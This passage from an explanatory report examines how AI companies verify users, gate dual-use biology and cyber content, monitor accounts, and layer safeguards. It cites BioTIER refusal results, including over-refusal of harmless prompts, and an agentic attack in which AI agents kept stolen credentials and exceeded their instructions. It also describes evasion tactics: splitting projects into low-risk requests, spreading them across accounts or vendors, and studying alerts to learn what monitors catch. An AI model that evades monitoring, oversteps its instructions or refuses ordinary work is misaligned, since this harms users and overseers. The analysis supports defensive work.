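These users had evaded Anthropic's regional limits and hadn't passed a verification programme, so the cases aren't evidence that vetted scientists abuse their access. But they do suggest that intent is hard to establish through vetting. A working scientist can provide a real employer and job title and a plausible project, and if Anthropic couldn't tell what these users intended from their requests, it probably couldn't have told from an application form either.

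Checking identity documents could have kept them out more reliably than checking location, because a passport is harder to disguise than an internet connection. But it would have done so by excluding everyone who came from the same places, including scientists whose work raised no concerns.

Verification can still deter misuse. Feldman and colleagues expect it to make misuse riskier for the user, because investigators could trace the work to a named person and the institution that vouched for them. That should discourage a scientist who fears losing their career. It would discourage someone working for a government laboratory much less, since the institution vouching for them might be the one that wanted the weapon.

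### Privacy and delay

These checks also burden honest applicants. They may have to give a government ID and a selfie to a company they know little about, and Anthropic by default also keeps approved users' data for safety monitoring. A security researcher who publishes under a false name, perhaps because a company has threatened to sue, has to reveal the real one. These requirements seem reasonable for someone who wants help with attacks on a power grid, but they are harder to justify for someone who just wants to confirm a flaw in their own software and whose requests a classifier keeps blocking.

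Approval can be quick. The security blogger at AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved that afternoon, when the Cyber Verification Program was only weeks old. Even the two-day target for Defense Access should be tolerable for planned work.

A defender in an emergency, as Hugging Face was last July, can't wait two weeks for Red Team Access. Organisations can avoid the problem by applying before anything goes wrong, but those with a security department are the most likely to think of it. Anthropic reduces the harm from the delay by granting applicants a lower tier, if they qualify, while it reviews their application for a higher one.

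Biologists have waited the longest for access. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported an immediate backlash over Fable 5's fallbacks in June, and months later professional biologists still had no general way to apply for the stronger model. Some of them may have lost little by using Opus. But Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents Claude as reducing the time and computing expertise that complex scientific work requires. If so, the delay probably did the most harm to small laboratories that couldn't hire a specialist instead.

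### Who can't apply

Many honest people lack the evidence that best distinguishes a professional from an impostor. Individual users of Daybreak must be adults, pay for a plan, own a suitable security key and live somewhere that OpenAI offers the programme. A 17-year-old who competes in security contests can't join, however skilled. An adult student can apply for Blue but not for Red.

Biology students depend on their institutions for access. OpenAI's programme accepts selected organisations, so an independent scientist has no organisation to apply through. Similarly, only a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory, can qualify for Anthropic's discounted plan for academic laboratories and then add other researchers. That plan is separate from Anthropic's verification programme. Any researcher can apply to Anthropic for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but credits only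 pay for usage and don't unlock the biology that Fable blocks.

People in poorer countries face several of these obstacles at once. A hospital there may have badly protected computers that need testing, but no security certificate, no published research and no programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. A large bank could meet Anthropic's requirements for Red Team Access much more easily. The requirements for Defense Access are far lower, and Anthropic considers it enough for most operators of critical infrastructure, so the hospital could still get help fixing flaws. It would probably have to hire an approved firm to simulate an attack.

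Project Glasswing started with similar inequalities. Its June expansion reached organisations in more than fifteen countries, which is a lot for a programme a few months old but still leaves out most of the world. Participants protect people elsewhere when they repair widely used software, but they can't repair a system used only in the hospitals of a country outside the programme.

### Companies as gatekeepers

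A rejected application can shut a researcher out of a whole line of work, whereas a refusal in a chat affects one request. OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This makes sense if places are scarce, but it favours people who are already influential. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Researchers who study the weaknesses of AI models may therefore need permission from the company whose product they plan to criticise.

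The US government works with Anthropic to review every application for Specialized Access, and it helped develop the biology scheme. It may therefore have a say in whether a foreign power company gets access to test its own grid. Officials may know about threats that Anthropic can't see, but they may also have political reasons to prefer some applicants.

Some users doubt the companies' motives. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a post that compares Anthropic's programmes with banks' know-your-customer checks, says it is unclear whether the company is genuinely worried about safety or wants legal protection if someone uses its AI in a serious attack. The motive could affect who gets access. A company concerned mainly with lawsuits has little reason to accept an honest applicant it is unsure about, while one concerned with safety should also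 consider the security flaws that the applicant would have fixed.

The companies accept that their restrictions have drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for people doing beneficial research, and says it has chosen to put safety first in dual-use cases. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* argued that, as far as Anthropic knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a capable cyber model to everyone. Anthropic planned to admit more infrastructure providers, maintainers of important open-source software and safety testers. A week later, Fable 5's stricter safeguards made a general release possible.

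These replies explain why the programmes are strict, but they don't help applicants rejected by mistake. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a verification decision or describe the checks behind it. Keeping the checks secret makes them harder to cheat, but it leaves honest applicants guessing which document to correct.

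## Combining the checks and watching use over time

A company that can verify some of its users still has to decide which requests need a verified user. In 2025, Wybitul proposed a system that classifies the content of an answer by risk, then checks whether the user has clearance for that category. A question about growing tomatoes never triggers a clearance check, while a detailed answer about virology goes only to someone with the right credential.

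### Clearance for kinds of content

Setting up and running the scheme takes four steps:

1. Experts sort sensitive content into categories by subject and risk. They break a large activity into separate pieces of knowledge, such as how to buy a material or operate a machine, and judge how often each piece serves harmless or harmful ends.
2. The company chooses a form of verification for each category. In Wybitul's biology example, anyone can get basic knowledge, gene-editing protocols require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.
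3. While the model writes an answer, the system checks whether the text belongs to a restricted category.
4. If it does and the user lacks clearance, the response depends on the risk and on how certain the classification is. The system can refuse and name the missing credential. In a borderline case, it can let the model continue but keep a fuller record and review the answer before the user sees it.

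An ID check would cost less than $2 per user, and Wybitul sees it mainly as a deterrent and a help to later investigations.

Wybitul considers several ways to carry out the third step. A company could train a separate model for each level of clearance and leave the restricted knowledge out of the public one, but it might then have to maintain dozens of models. Classifiers outside the model are more practical, though they are often weaker than the model they check. Wybitul suggests concentrating each category's knowledge in a small module inside the model. Whenever a module became active, the system would check the user's clearance. An attacker who kept the module inactive would also lose the knowledge stored in it. The idea is untested and depends on training that can confine knowledge to one module.

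### Whom the checks would inconvenience

If a company asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing, because they can still accept the refusal or verify themselves and get an answer. The company takes on some risk, because approved users receive content that nobody received before. Wybitul expects sufficiently strict checks to deter nearly all attackers, but does not test this.

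Clearance can also stop harmful requests that models currently answer. This burdens honest users more, because the company has to restrict content that is now freely available. To estimate the largest likely burden, Wybitul imagined a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens. A keyword search of the topics in a million Claude conversations suggested that it would affect 0.85% of them. Wybitul thought companies would probably accept this, since Anthropic's early classifiers wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries.

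That comparison is less favourable now that a newer version of those classifiers has refused only 0.05% of requests in a trial. The 0.85% would also fall mostly on a small group of people. By Wybitul's figures, biology of every kind made up 2.98% of conversations, so the crude system would interrupt more than a quarter of those conversations. Fable 5's launch was close to a real test of such a system, and it provoked an immediate backlash even though biology is a small part of chatbot use. But most biologists had no way to get clearance, unlike the users in Wybitul's scheme.

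Some problems would remain even with accurate classifiers. A dangerous project may consist entirely of steps that ordinary laboratories need, so a company may not be able to restrict any of them without hindering legitimate research. Researchers in some countries can't get the certificates that a company recognises, and Wybitul suggests manual approval for them in the meantime. Linking real names to questions also creates a record that someone could leak or use for surveillance.

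### Three levels of access in biology

SecureBio has worked out in detail what such categories might contain. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, divided 542 biology prompts according to who should get an answer:

| Number of prompts | Kind of content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 249 | Knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to get around the screening of DNA orders | Nobody, except specially vetted people who test safeguards |
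| 149 | Research with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of engineering viruses | Verified researchers whose institutions oversee them |
| 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts, and reviewers had to agree on each one in three rounds. A separate label marks prompts about the pathogens and toxins that governments control most tightly, so that a company could withhold answers to them even from verified researchers. Marshall and colleagues would also remove the most dangerous material from developers' training data.

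The team sent every prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. A response counted as a refusal if it left out the specific information requested, and as an answer if it supplied that information, even with a warning. Since all the prompts came from an ordinary user, the models should have refused all 398 prompts in the first two groups.

Refusal rates on those 398 prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best open-weight model, GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%. On the 144 harmless prompts, most models answered more than 98%, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%.

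The test doesn't measure whether a system can give verified researchers more help than the public. A model that refused all 398 prompts would get a perfect score on them, even if it couldn't distinguish the 149 reserved for researchers from the 249 off-limits to everyone. A working clearance system would also have to make that distinction, and a mistake could give a researcher catastrophic information or block ordinary laboratory work.

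Scores also changed within weeks. Marshall and colleagues tested four of the models again on 2 July 2026, using the same prompts and grading:

| Model | Refused in the first test | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

The models' scores on harmless prompts changed by only about two percentage points. Gemini's improvement seems to have come from a new filter outside the model. None of its refusals came from such a filter in the first test, but nearly all did in July. This supports the view that a company can block more dangerous requests without blocking many more harmless ones, at least when it starts with weak protections. The declines at the other two companies are a reason to keep testing models after release.

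The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that the Beam model scored 64.6% on the prompts that models should refuse, the second-highest score of the 13 models compared.

### One request from three users

Suppose a software maker announced a serious flaw last week and released a patch. Three people ask a chatbot for a working exploit. The chatbot's refusal system has a classifier for cyber requests and a list of cleared accounts, and the model has learned safe completion and how to respond when a user states a harmful purpose.

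The first user is anonymous and gives no reason. The classifier labels the request as exploit development, and the account has no clearance for that category. The user gets an explanation of the flaw and instructions for installing the repair, but no exploit.

The second user is also anonymous but says they look after a hospital's servers and need to convince their manager that the danger is real. The classifier gives the request the same label and the account still has no clearance, so the model still withholds the exploit. But it could use what the user says to make the rest of the answer more useful, by explaining how to check whether the servers run the affected version, how to protect them until the hospital can install the patch, and what to put in a memo to the manager.

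The third user is a penetration tester whose account is cleared for exploit development. The request gets the same label, but this time the clearance covers it. The model finds no sign of a harmful purpose in the conversation and writes the exploit, and the system keeps a record for later monitoring.

| User | Does the user get the exploit? | Which check decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, no reason | No | The action filter restricts the request, and the identity filter finds no clearance |
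| Anonymous, good reason | No | The same two checks, while the stated purpose shapes the safe part of the answer |
| Verified tester | Yes | The identity filter finds the clearance |

If the tester mentioned that the target was a former employer who hadn't agreed to a test, the intent filter should refuse despite the clearance. If any of the three asked for ransomware, the action filter would refuse regardless of who they were. All three could get help installing the repair. The system therefore needs to check the user's identity only for tasks between these extremes.

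If the hospital administrator is telling the truth, the system has withheld something useful. But last week's flaw is especially valuable to attackers, because many organisations haven't repaired it yet. Irregular suggests taking this timing into account. A company might refuse to write exploits for newly announced flaws but allow them for old ones that most organisations should have repaired. Irregular also recommends asking for verification above a certain level of technical difficulty, because undergraduate material is easy to find elsewhere, while people who need expert techniques mostly work for known organisations that can pass a check.

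### Harm spread over many requests

These checks judge one request at a time, so they can miss a dangerous project that a user has divided into harmless-looking parts. Suppose a filter scores how much harm each answer could add and blocks anything above 10. A project that would score 60 as a single request could become 30 requests that score 2 each, and the filter would allow all of them. More accurate scoring wouldn't help, because each answer adds little by itself.

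Wybitul's scheme makes this harder because many of the parts would fall into categories that require a credential, but parts in an open category would still get through. Attackers can also spread their work over several accounts so that no single account's history looks suspicious, or repeat a blocked request with small changes until one version succeeds.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real attack on about 50 organisations, in which one AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and other credentials between sessions. A filter that judged each agent's task separately would have had much less evidence of the attack than one that could connect the tasks.

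An attacker can also use models from several companies, none of which can see the others' conversations. The BioTIER results suggest that this often isn't necessary. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, and there were only ten that all 52 models consistently refused. The benchmark didn't check whether the answers were correct, so these figures don't measure how much the answers would help an attacker. Companies can partly make up for not seeing each other's conversations by sharing information about attacks. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it had disrupted, that it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

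### Watching accounts

To find a pattern, a company has to look at an account's activity over days or weeks and compare it with related accounts. Automated systems do most of this work and pass the most suspicious cases to human reviewers. A reviewer can dismiss the case, restrict the account, ban the user or contact the authorities.

Irregular recommends making some access provisional. A company could let a user start work, review the account periodically, and extend or withdraw access based on what the user has done. It should also monitor requests it refuses, since repeated attempts to get the same exploit are informative even if they all fail. A new user who immediately asks for advanced attack techniques deserves more suspicion than someone with a long record of defensive research.

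Honest new users have no such record, though, and a good record can mislead if a thief has taken over the account. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. A sudden change in how an account is used may be the best sign of theft.

The argument for monitoring is strongest if serious misuse takes many requests. Someone without expert training who wanted to make a biological weapon would probably need help with one problem after another, and the monitoring system would get a new chance to notice each time. If it notices each harmful request with probability q, the chance that it notices at least one of n requests is

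1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With a poor monitor that notices only 3% of harmful requests, the results would be:

| Harmful requests needed | Chance of noticing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 95% |

The company can therefore catch most long projects even if it misses most of the individual requests. By contrast, if it only filters requests and doesn't monitor use over time, an attacker can fail many times and needs only one request to get through.

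The formula holds only if the chances are independent, and they often aren't. A disguise that gets past the monitor once will probably do so again, so 100 requests may give the company far fewer than 100 separate chances. Even if the company detected 95% of attackers, ten out of 200 would escape notice.

Honest users accumulate alarms in the same way. If the monitor wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000, someone who sends 1,000 requests a month has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A company that banned people automatically after one alarm would soon lose most of its heaviest users, so a person has to review the case before any ban.

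An ID check can also make monitoring more effective, because bans work much better when the company knows who its users are. An anonymous attacker can open another account and start again with a clean history, while a verified one would need a new identity.

### When one request does more

Early chatbot users had to ask for advice, act on it and return with the next problem. Current models can carry out long tasks as agents, so an attacker may need to give only a few instructions. Fewer requests make detection less likely. In the table above, the chance of detection falls from 95% for a project of 100 requests to 26% for one of 10.

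Anthropic's findings suggest that this change has already reached cybercrime. WDEZ quotes the company as saying that in most of the operations in its September report, AI carried out or coordinated the work directly, often with several agents, rather than only answering questions. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic concluded that AI can now link many parts of an attack. This makes the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones less reliable, since an unskilled person can produce activity that used to indicate an expert.

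But an agent that receives one instruction may still take hundreds of actions, such as reading files, running programs and contacting other computers. If the model runs on the company's servers, the monitoring system can examine the text the agent produces at each step. The n in the formula should then count the agent's actions and may be larger than before. Each action may also provide stronger evidence than a question would, because the agent is doing the work rather than just discussing it.

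The agent's speed is a more serious problem. If it finishes an attack in two hours and a human reviewer needs a day, the ban comes too late to protect the first victim. An automated system could pause the agent immediately, but it would interrupt some legitimate work before anyone had checked the alarm. Late detection still helps against ordinary cybercrime, where much of the damage comes from repeating an attack on many victims, but it helps much less if the first target is a power grid.

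The argument that serious misuse takes many requests remains fairly strong in biology, because laboratory work still takes weeks and an attacker whose experiment fails has to come back for help. The argument would fail if a model could supply a complete, reliable design in one answer to someone who already had the skill to use it, so the most dangerous content still needs a filter that acts before the user sees the answer.

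The September report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that only one case, an attempt at distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos model. That could mean these models' stricter safeguards worked, but Fable 5 was available for only part of the period, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

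### Monitoring without keeping the data

Comparing today's requests with last week's requires storing last week's. Many businesses chose to use Claude or ChatGPT under an arrangement called zero data retention, in which the AI company discards each prompt and answer after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms have strong reasons to want this, because their prompts may contain financial records, patients' details or confidential legal advice. Some of them also have to notify their customers before another company can store such data.

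Anthropic ended the arrangement for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, then deletes them unless an automated system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. Staff can't read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers may look at flagged conversations, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Consumer accounts didn't change, since Anthropic was already keeping their conversations.

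On 19 August, OpenAI offered businesses an alternative. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented this as a contrast between the two companies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the system, called Private Safety Processing. Either the customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it encrypted and only the customer holds the keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but doesn't see the content, and it can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks the system is mistaken can choose to share the conversations as part of an appeal.

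Anthropic announced its own solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, more than 100 businesses helped to design it. The system works as follows:

1. The customer stores its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, and can encrypt them with its own keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems examine a moving window of recent activity. They look for signs such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.
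3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they send an alert to the customer.
4. The customer's own staff investigate. They may already have permission to read confidential material that an outsider could not.

Eligible customers could use Fable without data retention while they waited for the new system, which became available as a public beta in November. Pogorelec explains that each alert is a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers and can feed into security teams' existing software. The alerts also cover agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by breaking into an internal database that the user never asked them to enter. Amazon and Google run the safeguards themselves on Bedrock and Google Cloud, so the data never leaves their systems.

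This system seems well suited to a bank with a careless agent, a dishonest employee or a stolen password, because the bank wants to stop the misuse and has people who can investigate it. It seems weaker when the customer is the attacker. A criminal who set up a company to get access would receive the alerts about their own activity and could ignore them, or use them to learn what the monitor detects. Anthropic still has some protection, because its classifiers check each request and its general rules for zero data retention let it keep their results to enforce its policies. It can also choose which customers are eligible. OpenAI's design handles a dishonest customer more directly, since OpenAI receives its own signal.

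Honest customers also take on more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that a regulated firm now needs its own staff to review the alerts. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data. A large bank can easily afford this. A small company might leave alerts unread for days, in which case monitoring does little to stop a fast-moving agent.

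### What the layers cost

Each added layer can block honest users as well as attackers. Suppose a system has three layers, each of which wrongly blocks 2% of honest requests and misses 10% of harmful ones. If their mistakes are independent, the system blocks 5.9% of honest requests and misses 0.1% of harmful ones. If all three make exactly the same mistakes, the figures stay at 2% and 10%, the same as with one layer.

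Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. In the BioTIER test, one dangerous subject, which the researchers didn't name, accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that subject. This suggests that developers can share a blind spot, although the test covered separate models, not layers of one system. A company that trains its model and its classifier from the same list of dangers could easily give both the same blind spot.

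The order of the layers also matters, because an early filter may block a request before a later layer with more information can assess it. This often happened in the biology tasks described in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. Letting the model examine the files first might have allowed some legitimate research to proceed, but it would have taken longer and given the model a chance to help with a hidden threat.

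Mistakenly clearing an attacker is more dangerous than an ordinary mistake by one layer, because it also loosens the other layers. Suppose, as an invented example, that the classifier misses 1% of an uncleared attacker's requests and the model answers a tenth of those, so that one request in 1,000 succeeds. For a cleared account, the company switches off the classifier in that category, and the model answers 80% of requests. If one attacker in 100 obtains clearance and all attackers send the same number of requests, the overall success rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.9%. Nearly nine in ten successful requests would come from cleared attackers.

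Clearance may still be a good idea, since the calculation leaves out the professionals who can now do their work. A company can limit the damage by clearing each user only for the categories they need and continuing to monitor the account after approval. It could also require a fresh check when an account is first used for work its owner never described, although honest researchers change projects too.
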